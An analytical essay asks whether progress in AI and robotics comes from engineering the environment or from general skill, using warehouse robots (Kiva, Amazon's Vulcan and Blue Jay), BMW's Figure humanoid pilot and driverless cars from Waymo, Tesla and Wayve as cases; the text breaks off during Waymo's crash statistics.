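# Whether AI Progress Comes from Engineered Environments or from General Skill

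## Two ways to make a task possible for a machine

People can make a machine able to do a new task in two ways. One is environment engineering, which means changing the place where the task happens, the equipment around the machine or the way the machine trains, until a fairly limited machine succeeds. The other is building a machine with general skill, meaning the ability to do new tasks in unprepared places after about as little practice as a person needs. Most working systems combine the two, and it is often hard to tell from the outside how much of each they use.

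Engineers automated dishwashing by building surroundings that fit a simple machine. A dishwasher is a waterproof box with racks, jets of water and a timer. It does not search for dirty plates and cannot tell a plate from any other object. A person loads it, and inside the box each cycle runs much like the last. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, points out that nobody builds a Star Wars droid to wash dishes at the sink as a person would.

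The droid would have a far harder job than the dishwasher. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, imagines it taking an abrasive brush to a new nonstick skillet, or mistaking a tablet computer for a plate. The instruction "wash the dishes" is also vague. It might include collecting them from around the house, drying them, putting them away, and perhaps sweeping up a broken glass. A person at the sink resolves all of this without much thought. The dishwasher doesn't need to, because whoever loads it already has.

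### Polanyi's paradox and Autor's two tracks

A task can be hard to automate precisely because people do it without much thought. Conventional software needs a programmer who understands every step of a task and can write the steps down, as the economist David Autor explains in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015). Programmers can do this for payroll and alphabetical sorting. Autor calls such tasks "routine", meaning that people can fully codify them, however skilled or dull the work may be.

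For many other tasks, nobody can write the procedure. People can crack an egg on the edge of a bowl or name a bird from a glimpse, but they cannot say how they do it. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we know more than we can tell." It helps explain why computers could do formal reasoning long before they could work in a kitchen. People invented arithmetic and logic as explicit systems of rules, which programmers can copy, but perception and dexterity evolved, so programmers have to reverse-engineer them.

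Autor sees two tracks for automating work whose rules we cannot state. One is environmental control, in which engineers regularise the surroundings so that an inflexible machine can manage without those rules. His best example is that car plants use robots to install windshields on the assembly line, while the companies that replace broken ones send technicians. Removing the old glass and preparing the frame of a car that has been driven for years takes more adaptation than a robot could affordably offer when he wrote. Roads are an older example, easily overlooked because they are so familiar. Cars need smooth, hard ground, which nature seldom provides. By a figure Autor takes from Wikipedia, roads, parking lots and similar surfaces cover about 43,000 square miles of the lower 48 states, roughly the area of Ohio. He puts Kiva's shelf-carrying warehouse robots and Google's map-dependent car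 on the same track.

The other approach is machine learning, where the machine infers the tacit rules from examples. If a programmer defines a chair as something with legs, a seat and a back, the program will miss stools, but if the back is optional, it will include small tables. A learning algorithm instead works through a large collection of labelled pictures and builds a statistical model of which features go with the label "chair". A good model also recognises chairs that were not in the collection.

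Autor found the tools of the time usually so-so, though sometimes uncannily accurate. He also repeated the concern that a program might never work out from pictures alone that a chair is for sitting on. A decade of progress has dated his examples of failure, but the distinction between the two approaches has held up better.

### Floridi's envelope

Autor describes two tracks, and Floridi (2011) argues that progress has come mainly from one of them, adapting the environment to the machine. *Children of the Fourth Revolution* divides AI into an engineering project, which reproduces the outcomes of intelligent behaviour, and a cognitive one, which tries to produce intelligence itself. Floridi judged the first an astounding success and the second a dismal failure. In robotics, the envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi extends the word to any surroundings that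 people arrange so that machines can work in them, and holds that we have been "enveloping" the world for decades without quite noticing. He argued that if drones and driverless vehicles were getting around more easily in 2011, it was because their surroundings had become better suited to limited machines, not because machines had become intelligent. He maintained this view in a later lecture, announced by the Moritz College of Law as *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which presents AI as successful agency decoupled from intelligence.

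Floridi's 2019 article explains the mechanism by separating the complexity of a problem from its difficulty. Complexity is the computation a problem takes, in steps and memory, and difficulty is the skill it takes, especially manual skill. Tying a shoelace is simple but difficult, washing a large pile of dishes is complex but easy, and ironing shirts is both complex and difficult. Computers handle complexity very well and difficulty poorly, so the way forward, in his view, is to turn difficult tasks into complex ones by redesigning the surroundings. In 2016, for example, Nike released a shoe that laces itself using a sensor, a battery, a motor and a system of cables, so no robot had to learn to tie a bow.

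Floridi uses ironing to test the idea. A team at Carlos III University of Madrid had built TEO, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall that could iron a shirt once someone had put it on the board. The team expected people to have robots like TEO in their homes. Floridi strongly doubted this and expected box-shaped machines that would take in wrinkled clothes and return them ironed.

Floridi concedes that the more capable a machine is, the less enveloping it needs, so a machine's success by itself cannot show whether he is right. Suppose a delivery robot fails to cross a town one year and manages it ten years later. The town may have added ramps and better maps, or the robot may have improved. To find out which, someone has to test the old robot in the changed town, or the new robot in the town as it was.

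Floridi's idea of enveloping is also too broad. The abstract of his talk *Enveloping the World* cites more people online, more documents, more algorithms, more sensors and more satellites as evidence for the trend. If all of these count as enveloping, so does nearly any technical progress, and it is hard to imagine a success that would count against him. The idea is more useful with narrower categories.

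### The place, the interface and the training setup

People can engineer the place, the interface or the training setup, and it pays to keep them apart.

The place is the physical surroundings and the objects in them, such as the waterproof box, the assembly line and the paved road. The interface is what the machine can sense of its surroundings and what actions it can take in them. A radio tag on a parcel means that a machine doesn't have to recognise the parcel. Floridi mentions financial markets, where all the relevant data are machine-readable and a program can act on them in fractions of a second. Robbins suggests sensors in the road that a car could read directly, so that mud on a stop sign or heavy fog would no longer matter. With a language model, the interface is mostly software that engineers call the harness, which is the code around the model that determines what it sees, remembers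 and can do.

The training setup is everything the machine practises on, including the data, the simulator, the tasks and the scoring. Unlike the place and the interface, it is gone by the time the machine goes to work, so a visitor can't see it the way they can see the fences and tags in a factory. A robot that performs well in an ordinary, unprepared kitchen may still depend on years of hand-tuning in a laboratory.

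Here Autor's distinction differs from the one between environment engineering and general skill. His chair-recogniser belongs to the machine-learning track, since no one has changed the chairs to make them easier to recognise. But it learns, in Autor's words, from "a vast set of curated examples of labeled objects", and people have to do the curating. The medical systems that Floridi cites also depend on data that people curated. One learned to diagnose childhood diseases from 101.6 million data points, drawn from the records of more than 1.3 million visits to a medical centre in Guangzhou. Another, which DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, matched or beat experts at recommending referrals for a range of retinal diseases after training on only 14,884 scans. Floridi takes the small number as a sign that quality can make up for a lack of quantity, but quality here means careful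 curation by people.

The purest case uses no human examples. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. It used reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error that makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In nine hours it played 44 million games and, according to Floridi, became the best chess player on earth. By comparison, a standard 2018 reference collection, selected from the whole history of chess, held about 6.3 million games.

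This was possible because chess has what Floridi calls constitutive rules, which generate every legal move and without which there is no chess. The rules of football only constrain play. People kicked balls about before anybody wrote rules for it, and the rules do not determine what a player's legs can do. A program that has constitutive rules can produce as much correct training data as it needs. Floridi calls turning a process into this sort of game "ludification", and he expects developers to try it wherever they can. He says it fails for brain tumours, because nobody knows the exact rules by which they grow, and perhaps nobody ever will, so a program cannot generate data as good as scans of real patients.

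Autor's division puts AlphaZero under machine learning, while Floridi counts ludification as enveloping. Both descriptions are correct, because the program worked out the tacit part of chess for itself, but did so in a world of 64 squares where every position was visible and every result was beyond dispute. Robots that learn in simulation seldom learn in such a simple setting, and their engineers often do a great deal of environment shaping, which means hand-tuning the rewards, observations, actions, starting states and stopping rules until the learning works. Autor's division would also put such a robot under machine learning, even though people have heavily engineered its environment.

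### General skill and how to measure it

A machine trained in an engineered setup can still have general skill, just as pupils can do things their school never taught them. The skill is less general if people have to rebuild the setup for each new task. A test of general skill must therefore measure how much effort it takes to teach the machine a new task, rather than how well it does one it has already learned.

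The AI researcher François Chollet has proposed a measure along these lines. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to him written as a dialogue, reports that he defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently a system picks up a new skill or adapts to surroundings it did not anticipate. The definition has four parts. Scope is the range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far those tasks lie from anything the system has encountered before. Priors are what the system has built in, and experience is the practice it gets. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less prior knowledge and practice. If they had the same priors and practice, it is the one that can do less familiar tasks. Chollet states this formally using algorithmic information theory, which measures information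 by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

High skill at one task is therefore weak evidence of generality. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs a series of tests based on Chollet's idea, argues that developers with unlimited priors or unlimited training data can "buy" whatever level of skill they want, which hides how well the system generalises. In nine hours of chess training, AlphaZero played 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. The same algorithm also learned shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in 12 hours and Go in 13 days. The learning method carries over from one board game to the next, but the trained chess player does not, so each game needed its own training run.

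ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans. A popular alternative defines it as a system that can automate most economically valuable work, which ARC Prize considers a useful goal but not a measure of intelligence. A system could meet the popular definition but not ARC Prize's if its environment were engineered for it. Enough money spent on rebuilding workplaces might automate most of the economy with machines that learn nothing new, much as dishwashers and washing machines took over a good part of housework.

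Both speakers in *On a measure of intelligence* question whether intelligence is the same thing as learning efficiency. One thinks of intelligence as a capacity and of acquiring a skill as a process. The other doubts that such a broad notion comes down to learning efficiency alone, but finds it hard to deny that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough here, because the resources needed to get a machine to do a new job don't depend on whether we call it intelligent.

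Counting the practice behind a skill is the harder problem. A person who learns to load an unfamiliar dishwasher in one minute draws on a childhood of picking things up and dropping them, and a robot that learns it from fifty demonstrations may draw on thousands of hours of recorded practice from other robots. Comparing these whole histories is nearly impossible. The extra practice and human help that a new task requires are much easier to count, and they are also what the robot's owner pays for.

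### How this differs from the bitter lesson

Readers who know the field may take this for an older argument about general methods and expert knowledge. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), summarizes that argument. In a March 2019 blog post, Richard Sutton, a leading figure in RL, drew what he called the bitter lesson from 70 years of research: general methods that use computation eventually win by a wide margin. Championship chess and Go programs contain no strategies specific to those games, statistics has steadily displaced linguistics in speech recognition, and computer vision has similarly shifted toward general methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that all the famous successes had needed a great deal of human ingenuity.

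AI100's panel took a position between the two views, and noted that even learning systems do better with an architecture suited to the task. It also suggested that deep learning's dominance might be ending, which has not happened.

Sutton's bitter lesson concerns what people build into a system, while environment engineering concerns what they build around it, and a system can rely on either one without the other. AlphaZero follows the lesson almost completely, with a generic algorithm, a great deal of computation and no chess knowledge beyond the rules, but it works only within a perfectly specified game. Conversely, a robot full of hand-written knowledge could conceivably cope in any kitchen. The ample evidence that learning beats hand-coding therefore doesn't settle how much the learner depends on its surroundings. Brooks's reply is more relevant, since some of the ingenuity he has in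 mind may go into data, simulators and scoring. But he is counting the effort behind each success, which doesn't show whether the next task will take much less effort or just as much.

### Three questions for every case

Robbins wants to know a machine's inputs, outputs, function, boundaries and training data. He drew up this list to decide when society should accept machines whose reasoning nobody can explain, but it also serves well as an inventory of what people engineered. The boundaries describe the place, the inputs and outputs describe the interface, and the training data are a large part of the training setup. The list leaves out the scoring and the simulator, which matter a great deal in RL.

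Two ways to test whether a machine depends on engineered surroundings are to try it in places or on tasks that the developers kept out of training, known as a held-out test, and to remove the engineering. Removing the engineering is cruder but often more informative, as when one imagines the windshield robot in a repair shop. Both kinds of evidence need care, because a kitchen that is new to the robot may closely resemble the hundred kitchens it trained in, and because people rely on prepared surroundings too. The asphalt that Autor describes was laid for human drivers. The fair test is to compare how far the machine's performance drops with how far a person's would drop after the same change.

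The two approaches differ in how much human work each new task needs, including labelling, mapping, demonstrating, tuning rewards and rebuilding the workplace. Even an enormous amount of work is compatible with general skill if people do it once and it serves thousands of tasks. If people have to repeat all that work for every task, that is a sign of environment engineering, however clever the machine looks. The dishwasher is an extreme case, because engineers had to design a different machine to wash shirts.

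## Warehouses and factories

*Coordinating Hundreds of Cooperative, Autonomous Vehicles in Warehouses* (Wurman, D'Andrea and Mountz, 2008) describes how an online order for two books can require four workers. A large bookseller stocks hundreds of thousands of products, so sending someone across the building for each order would waste time. Instead, each picker works in a separate zone and gathers books for many orders at once, so the two books may come from two pickers. This mixes the orders together, and an expensive sorting machine is needed to separate them. A third worker places the books on the machine one at a time, barcode up, and a fourth collects the sorted books from the chutes and packs them.

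The three men had founded Kiva Systems to do this differently. Mick Mountz came from Webvan, an online grocer that spent several hundred million dollars opening a few highly automated warehouses but never cut its costs enough to make money on orders. According to Xconomy's *Kiva's Robots Hit Their Stride…er, Slide*, he realised that people are very good at recognising and grabbing items, but spend most of their time in a warehouse walking. Kiva therefore automated the walking and had people continue to pick up the items.

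### How a Kiva warehouse works

Kiva keeps goods on pods, shelving units three feet square with room underneath for a low robot called a drive unit. The pods stand on a grid in the middle of the building. People stay at workstations around the edge.

When an order comes in, central software assigns it to a station and selects pods that hold the products, preferring those that are nearby or hold several of them. A robot drives to the chosen pod, slides underneath and lifts it. The robot navigates with a stored map of the warehouse and markers on the floor, as Scientific American reported. MIT MechE's *Alumni Spotlight* describes the markers as stickers that the robots photograph as they pass. The robot chooses its route with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network. At the station it joins a short queue and, if necessary, turns the pod so that the correct one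 of its four sides faces the worker. Lights and laser pointers show the worker which bin to take the product from and which box to put it in. After the worker picks up and scans the product, the robot parks the pod near the stations if its contents sell quickly, or at the back of the room if they don't.

Each part of this arrangement spares the robot a hard problem. Markers on the floor mean it doesn't have to work out its location from its surroundings. It lifts every pod the same way, whether the pod holds paper clips or books. People stay at the edge, so they rarely step in front of it. The robot never touches the products, so adding a new one takes almost no extra work beyond having a person scan it and put it in a bin.

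Wurman and colleagues acknowledged that the "controlled, known environment" of the warehouse greatly simplified the design and made the system practical, while robots for search and rescue or landmine detection were still a long way from being cost effective. They also described many of their AI techniques as textbook implementations of well-known algorithms, and the inventive part was how the warehouse was arranged.

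Kiva handled surprises in a similar way. At one customer's site, an electrician had to drive a large cherry picker onto the floor to reach the rafters. Kiva's staff blocked off the area in the software, and the robots went around it while picking continued elsewhere. The robots adjusted to the change only after a person had noticed it and put it on their map.

Kiva gave its robots a new task without giving them a new skill. In its first permanent installation, which opened in 2006 at a Pennsylvania warehouse of the office-supply company Staples, workers still pushed finished cartons onto a conveyor. At a second Staples site, near Denver, Kiva put the cartons on pods as well. The same robots could then replace the conveyor, carrying each carton from the worker who set it up to the picker, then to quality control and shipping. The robots could do any job that consisted of moving something that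 fitted on a pod, but adding more pods would not have enabled them to pick up a book.

In Kiva's system, a new pod face reached the worker every six seconds, which allowed 600 order lines an hour, a line being one product on one order. Claimed peaks for the best conventional systems were 200 to 400 lines per picker, and most warehouses got somewhat less. Staples' workers filled orders more than twice as fast on the Kiva side of the building as on the conveyor side. At a candy warehouse where the picker had previously driven a forklift, the gain was five- or sixfold. These are the founders' own figures, and the six-second interval comes partly from their test facility, but Staples expanded its first system from 30 robots to more than 150.

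D'Andrea (2011) lists more than a dozen installations, one of them with 1,000 robots. Amazon bought the company in 2012 (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019) and had deployed more than a million warehouse robots of all kinds by July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Amazon cans a major warehouse robotics project*. The drive units have spread widely despite having little general skill. A drive unit would soon get lost without the markers, and it could not lift ordinary fixed shelves.

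### Amazon's attempts at grasping

Amazon inherited a system in which people still did all the grasping, and has since built several robots to take over some of it. One early family, which includes Sparrow, uses machine vision and suction cups, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Suction makes grasping easier because the software only has to find one patch of surface that a cup can seal against, rather than plan where several fingers go. It doesn't solve the awkward problem of getting things into and out of a crowded shelf.

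Amazon built Vulcan to stow new stock and pick items for orders in the tall, crowded fabric pods that its mobile robots carry. Until then, people had done the stowing by hand, according to The Robot Report. For picking, Vulcan has an arm with a camera and a suction cup. The software uses the camera's view of the compartment to select the item and the best spot to hold it by, then to check that nothing else comes out with it, according to Chain Store Age. Stowing takes more contact. Force sensors measure how hard the tool is pushing so that it can shift the items in a bin to make room for another, as Inbound Logistics' *Enter* describes. Amazon trained the system on thousands of real examples that included touch and force data as well as images.

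Amazon says that its Vulcan robot can pick and stow about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses, at speeds comparable to those of its staff, and can detect when it can't move an item and needs a person's help. Stowing had become three times as fast in 18 months, according to Aaron Parness, who leads the work. *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025) reports that the trial in Spokane, Washington, had grown from six robots to 30 by June 2025. Vulcan had processed more than 500,000 orders there and at a site in Hamburg, according to Digital Commerce 360. Amazon planned to install thousands of the robots, according to The Boston Globe's *Amazon's newest robot, made in Massachusetts, gains a sense of touch*, and Fortune (2025) reported that the next rollouts would be in the United States and Germany in 2026. All of the performance figures come from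 Amazon and are for a robot still on trial.

Vulcan has more general skill than anything Kiva built because it handles varied goods directly. Amazon also didn't have to replace the pods, which people still fill alongside the robot. But Amazon chose the robot's tasks carefully. Vulcan mainly handles the top and bottom of the eight-foot pods, which saves people from bending down or fetching a ladder, as RetailWire explains, and people do much of the rest. The shelves still come to the robot, so it never has to find its way to an unfamiliar one.

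The 75% figure is a share of item types, so it could represent a larger or smaller share of the actual work, depending on whether the products that are hard to handle are also the popular ones. It also doesn't separate products Vulcan had practised on from products that were new to it, as a held-out test would. A warehouse that needs a person for the remaining quarter has to keep someone nearby, so the labour saving may be well below 75%.

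In October 2025 Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a set of ceiling-mounted arms that picked, stowed and consolidated items in a single workspace. Amazon was testing it in South Carolina and said that it could handle roughly 75% of the item types stored there. But the company shelved it in January 2026 and moved the team to other projects, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026), which drew on reporting by Business Insider. heise online's *Amazon takes packing robot Blue Jay out of service* reports that it was in use for less than half a year. Jacobs, in *Amazon quietly cancels Blue Jay warehouse robot months after debut*, writes that Amazon confirmed it would use the core technology elsewhere.

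Sen (2026), in *Amazon Abandons Blue Jay Warehouse Robot In Less Than Six Months*, summarises the reported reasons as high cost, complex manufacturing and trouble putting the machine into service. None of these concerns the robot's ability to grasp objects. TechRepublic relays that Amazon was also moving its same-day warehouses from an older design, known internally as "Local Vending Machine", to a modular one called "Orbital" that it expected to be easier to install and expand. A machine that hangs from the ceiling of a particular kind of warehouse probably loses much of its value when the owner stops building that kind. If so, Blue Jay still depended on a particular kind of building, despite its improved grasping.

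### What five million industrial robots show

Factories have relied on prepared surroundings for much longer than warehouses have. The typical industrial robot is an arm that stays in one place and does a clearly defined set of tasks, such as welding, gluing or lifting, with great precision. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) describes the robots that the carmaker has used for decades in this way. Fixtures hold each part in a set position for the arm.

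Factories now use this approach on a large scale. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation, a trade body, forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark* reports that about 59% of the new robots were for handling and machine tending (loading and unloading other machines) and 16% were for welding and soldering.

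These numbers count robots whether or not they use AI, so they can't measure AI or prove that factories don't need it. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses a standard definition of an industrial robot: an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes. The definition doesn't mention learning or vision. An arm that has repeated one movement for ten years counts once, and so does an arm that uses a neural network to pick parts from a jumbled bin. Market Business News also notes that the totals are not a count of humanoids or of machines using the latest AI models.

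The statistics also leave out much of the engineering, including the fences, fixtures and conveyors around each arm and the hours that people spend programming it. A Kiva drive unit falls outside the definition because it has no arm. The federation counts service robots separately, and companies bought almost 250,000 professional ones in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. The figures do show that machines fixed in one place can be worth buying by the million, and a humanoid has to compete with them.

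### A humanoid on the line at BMW

Makers of humanoid robots promise that their robots will work in existing workplaces without changes to them. Factories already have aisles, racks and tools that suit a human body, so a robot with a similar body could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the station. The federation's definition also requires a humanoid to work autonomously in surroundings designed for people, and to look like a person, though it doesn't need legs.

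Humanoid sales are still small. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that about 7,000 went to industrial and professional users in 2025, less than 1% of that year's industrial and professional service robots combined. Many weren't doing productive work; research institutions bought some, and companies used others to generate training data. Carmakers, which adopted humanoids early, had only single- or double-digit numbers in their plants. The article cites a Bank of America forecast of 1.2 million shipments by 2030, which would require much faster adoption than anything seen so far.

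The BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, ran one of the few pilots with published numbers. Figure 02, a humanoid robot from the California company Figure, loaded sheet metal for welding. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, a worker does this task by taking parts from racks or bins and placing them on a fixture. Conventional six-axis robots then weld the parts and pass them to the main line. Figure 02 had to place three parts per cycle, within a tolerance of 5 millimetres.

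Figure 02 loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation, during a pilot that lasted ten months according to BMW and eleven according to Figure. Those hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about 25 working weeks. The robot averaged 72 parts an hour, or one cycle of three parts every 150 seconds, while the requirement was 84 seconds. The parts went into about 30,000 cars, or three per car, so the robot may have spent much of its time waiting for the line, and the gap doesn't prove that it was slow.

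Figure also set targets of correct placement in more than 99% of cycles and no human interventions. It did not publish how often the robot met these targets, and Assembly Magazine likewise describes them as goals. Figure mentions that it logged interventions, so there were probably some, and it names the forearm as the part that failed most often. BMW Group concluded that humanoids can do precise, repetitive steps safely. That seems fair based on the published record, but without failure and intervention rates, nobody outside the two companies can compare the robot with the worker whose job it was doing.

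The pilot tested general skill only slightly. Figure 02 repeated the same task with the same kind of parts at the same fixture, using movements it had learned in a test environment before it came to the line. BMW chose the body shop because automation there was already extensive and the workers were used to it. Transport robots delivered nearly all the material. BMW connected the humanoid to its other systems through standard interfaces, and BMW Group reports that the pilot also led to additional barriers and partitions and better 5G coverage in the hall.

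The barriers kept people away from the robot but did not help it hold a piece of metal. That separation undercuts the claim that a humanoid can simply take a place among human workers. The better network was part of the interface. In the humanoid's favor, the racks and the welding fixture were the sort of equipment a worker would use, and Figure 02 walked more than 200 miles in front of them. BMW also found that the move from the laboratory to regular shifts went faster than expected. This gives some support to the narrow claim that a robot with legs and hands can work at a station meant for a person. The pilot did not test whether it could walk over to the next station and learn that job in an afternoon, which is the question that matters for general skill.

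Even one task appears to have taken a lot of work. In November 2024, when Figure was claiming up to 1,000 placements a day, BimmerLife (2024) reported that the cycle time had to fall by four minutes to meet production standards. If the standard was already 84 seconds, the robot had started at more than five minutes per cycle. People also get faster with practice, but Figure's engineers developed special algorithms for hand-eye coordination and built tools for calibrating each robot on site. Some of that work should carry over to other jobs, though nobody can yet say how much.

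BMW's projects for 2026 come closer to testing whether robots can work without an engineered environment. BMW Group (2026) announced in June that the next model, Figure 03, would start on a logistics task in Spartanburg. The robot would pick unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. This removes one piece of engineering, the neat presentation of parts. The announcement includes no results.

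At its Leipzig plant, BMW is trying a different humanoid, AEON, from the Swiss robotics division of the measurement company Hexagon. AEON has a human-like torso but rolls on wheels, and users can fit it with different hands, grippers or scanners. After a first test in December 2025, BMW scheduled further tests for April 2026 and a pilot from that summer, covering both high-voltage battery assembly and component manufacturing. Because it covers two kinds of work, the Leipzig pilot could show how much extra work a second task requires, which Spartanburg's first pilot could not. BMW's teams also intend to test how workstations can be adapted, so the company expects to change the workplace somewhat even with a humanoid.

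### When it pays to rebuild

Whether a company should rebuild a workplace or buy a more capable robot depends largely on how much identical work it has. Suppose rebuilding costs F and saves s per item, and the company handles N items before it has to change the layout again. Rebuilding pays if s × N is greater than F. When N is large, even a very small saving per item can justify a great deal of engineering.

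Wurman and colleagues describe an imaginary bookseller that ships 100,000 boxes a day and employs 75 people at a time, over two shifts, to pick, sort and pack. With Kiva, 25 stations and about 200 robots would do the work, and the bookseller would need 50 fewer people at a time. At $10 an hour, that saves $8,000 a day, or $2 million over a year of 250 working days. The saving is only 8 cents a box, so at the same rate a depot that shipped 1,000 boxes a day would save $20,000 a year, which would not pay for much machinery. Kiva's founders usually projected that a system would pay for itself in one to three years. If labour were the only saving, that would imply a price of $2 million to $6 million for the bookseller.

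The cost of rebuilding varies widely, which weakens the usual case against environment engineering. Where equipment is cheap to move, part of the reason for wanting a general robot disappears. Conventional warehouse automation typically cost tens of millions of dollars and took 12 to 24 months to bring into service. It was hard to move, and few systems could be expanded in small steps, so owners had to buy capacity for several years ahead. Kiva needed no fixed infrastructure of that kind. It could open a 50-station warehouse in weeks and had set up two-station systems in a single day. Customers could start small and add robots as orders grew, so a mistaken forecast cost them much less. Amazon's reported turn to modular same-day warehouses follows the same logic.

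A wide variety of products favours general skill, but the effect depends on which part of the job the machine does. Wurman and colleagues note that older automated storage systems achieved very high throughput with uniform products such as CDs but rarely performed as promised with a broad mixture. Kiva avoided this problem by storing the mixture on identical pods and paying people to handle the individual products. A company that wants to replace those people has to restrict its goods, standardise the packaging or build a robot that can handle most of the items as they are. The last option becomes attractive when there are hundreds of thousands of products from many manufacturers, and Vulcan is an attempt to build such a robot.

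General skill also has a large fixed cost, but the robot's maker can spread the cost of research and training over every customer, whereas a conveyor that fits one building is of little use in another. This is the best economic argument for humanoids. A plant may have hundreds of small jobs, each with too little volume to justify its own machine. If one robot could learn all of them with little help, it could be slower than a dedicated machine at every job and still cost less overall. The plant could also keep using the robot when the product changed.

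BMW's first pilot was not a good test of this argument, because loading the same parts for 30,000 cars is the sort of repetitive, high-volume work that dedicated machines do best. Yet a person normally did it, in a hall full of robots. Presumably something about getting flexible sheet metal out of racks made conventional automation unattractive, although neither company explains what. Humanoids may first become worth their cost in otherwise automated places like this, where the last manual step was too awkward or too expensive to automate by conventional means.

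Progress in AI helps conventional industrial robots as well as humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics expects better vision and sensing, along with easier programming and integration, to make the conventional ones cheaper to install and to attract new kinds of customers. If a small manufacturer can set up a conventional arm in a day, F falls, jobs that used to need a general robot become worth engineering, and humanoids have to compete with a cheaper alternative.

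Knowing how much it costs to move a robot to a second job after its first would settle most of this question, but Figure has not published that number for its humanoids. BMW says that development for the sorting task runs in parallel at its own plant and at Figure. This suggests that the new job needs a fair amount of new work, although some of the effort must go into Figure 03 itself, which is also new. If the sorting takes months of engineering and the next job takes months more, BMW would be paying to change the robot for each task, much as factories have long paid to change the line. The human-shaped body would then have saved it little beyond the cost of new fixtures.

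## Driverless cars

A taxi company cannot rearrange a city the way a carmaker can put fixtures wherever its robots need them, but it can prepare a very detailed description of the city and load that into the car. Autor argued in 2015 that Google's self-driving car depended on such a description. He wrote that computer scientists sometimes remarked that the car drove on maps rather than on roads.

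Autor compared the car to a train running on invisible tracks. It navigated by checking its sensor readings against hand-curated maps of the exact positions of roads, signals, signs and obstacles. It could brake or turn for pedestrians and other cars by itself, but a human operator had to take over when it met an unexpected detour, or a crossing guard where the map had a traffic signal.

Google's project became Waymo, which now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with no operator on board to take over, so that part of Autor's description is out of date. Waymo still uses the maps and some human help, though the help now comes remotely.

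### How Waymo's system works

Waymo maps a city before it offers rides there. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company plans to reach Madrid in 2027, and that human drivers are expected to map the streets and specialists to test the cars before any commercial service. The map records fixed features such as lanes, kerbs and signals. The car can work out its position precisely by matching its surroundings against the map, and the software can treat most of what doesn't match as something that moves or has changed.

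The cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Cameras can capture signs and the colour of traffic signals but work poorly in glare. Lidar gives exact shapes day and night, while radar measures speed directly and works better in fog. The software combines data from all three to track nearby people and vehicles, predict where they will go and choose a path.

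Waymo also limits where and when the cars drive. Regulators call these limits the operational design domain, meaning the places, types of road and conditions in which a company may run its cars without a driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves a domain for each company and publishes a description of it.

When the software is uncertain, the car can send a request to a remote worker. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) calls these workers "fleet response" agents and says they answer the software's queries about a particular situation. Answering queries is different from steering the car with a joystick, although San Francisco's fire department also describes Waymo's staff trying to reposition stuck cars remotely. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70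 remote operators in March 2026 for about 3,000 cars. Even if all 70 were on duty at once, each would be responsible for about 43 cars, too many to watch continuously.

### Tesla and Wayve's bet on one driver

Tesla and the British company Wayve are trying to do without the detailed map. Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network that it trains on driving recorded by its customers' cars. The network has to identify lanes and signals from the images while the car is driving. If it can do this well enough, starting service in a new city should take little more than permission and some cars, and the cars should be cheaper without lidar.

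Tesla has provided much less driverless service by which to judge it. When it began offering rides in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) calls Waymo the virtually undisputed leader and reports that federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after it launched in Austin. Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, all claim that their technology is safer than human drivers. But when the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared driverless cars with human drivers, it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company's mileage was available (Carrier Management, 2026).

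Wayve trains a single network to turn sensor input into driving, and has tested its cars in cities absent from the training data, with a person ready to take over. These held-out tests provide more direct evidence about general skill than Waymo's ordinary service can. A good result would mean the car can handle unfamiliar junctions and road markings without local preparation.

Wayve's tests of a few days in each new city can support a claim about general skill, but they cannot show that the car is safe enough to drive alone, because serious crashes are so rare. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. By a standard statistical rule, if a car drives n miles without such a crash, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/n per mile. Showing that a car is at least as safe as those drivers would therefore take about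 14 million miles without a serious crash. Wayve's tests cover far fewer miles, and the person at the wheel may prevent crashes that the test is meant to count.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven far enough for a statistical comparison with human drivers. On its safety page, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance.

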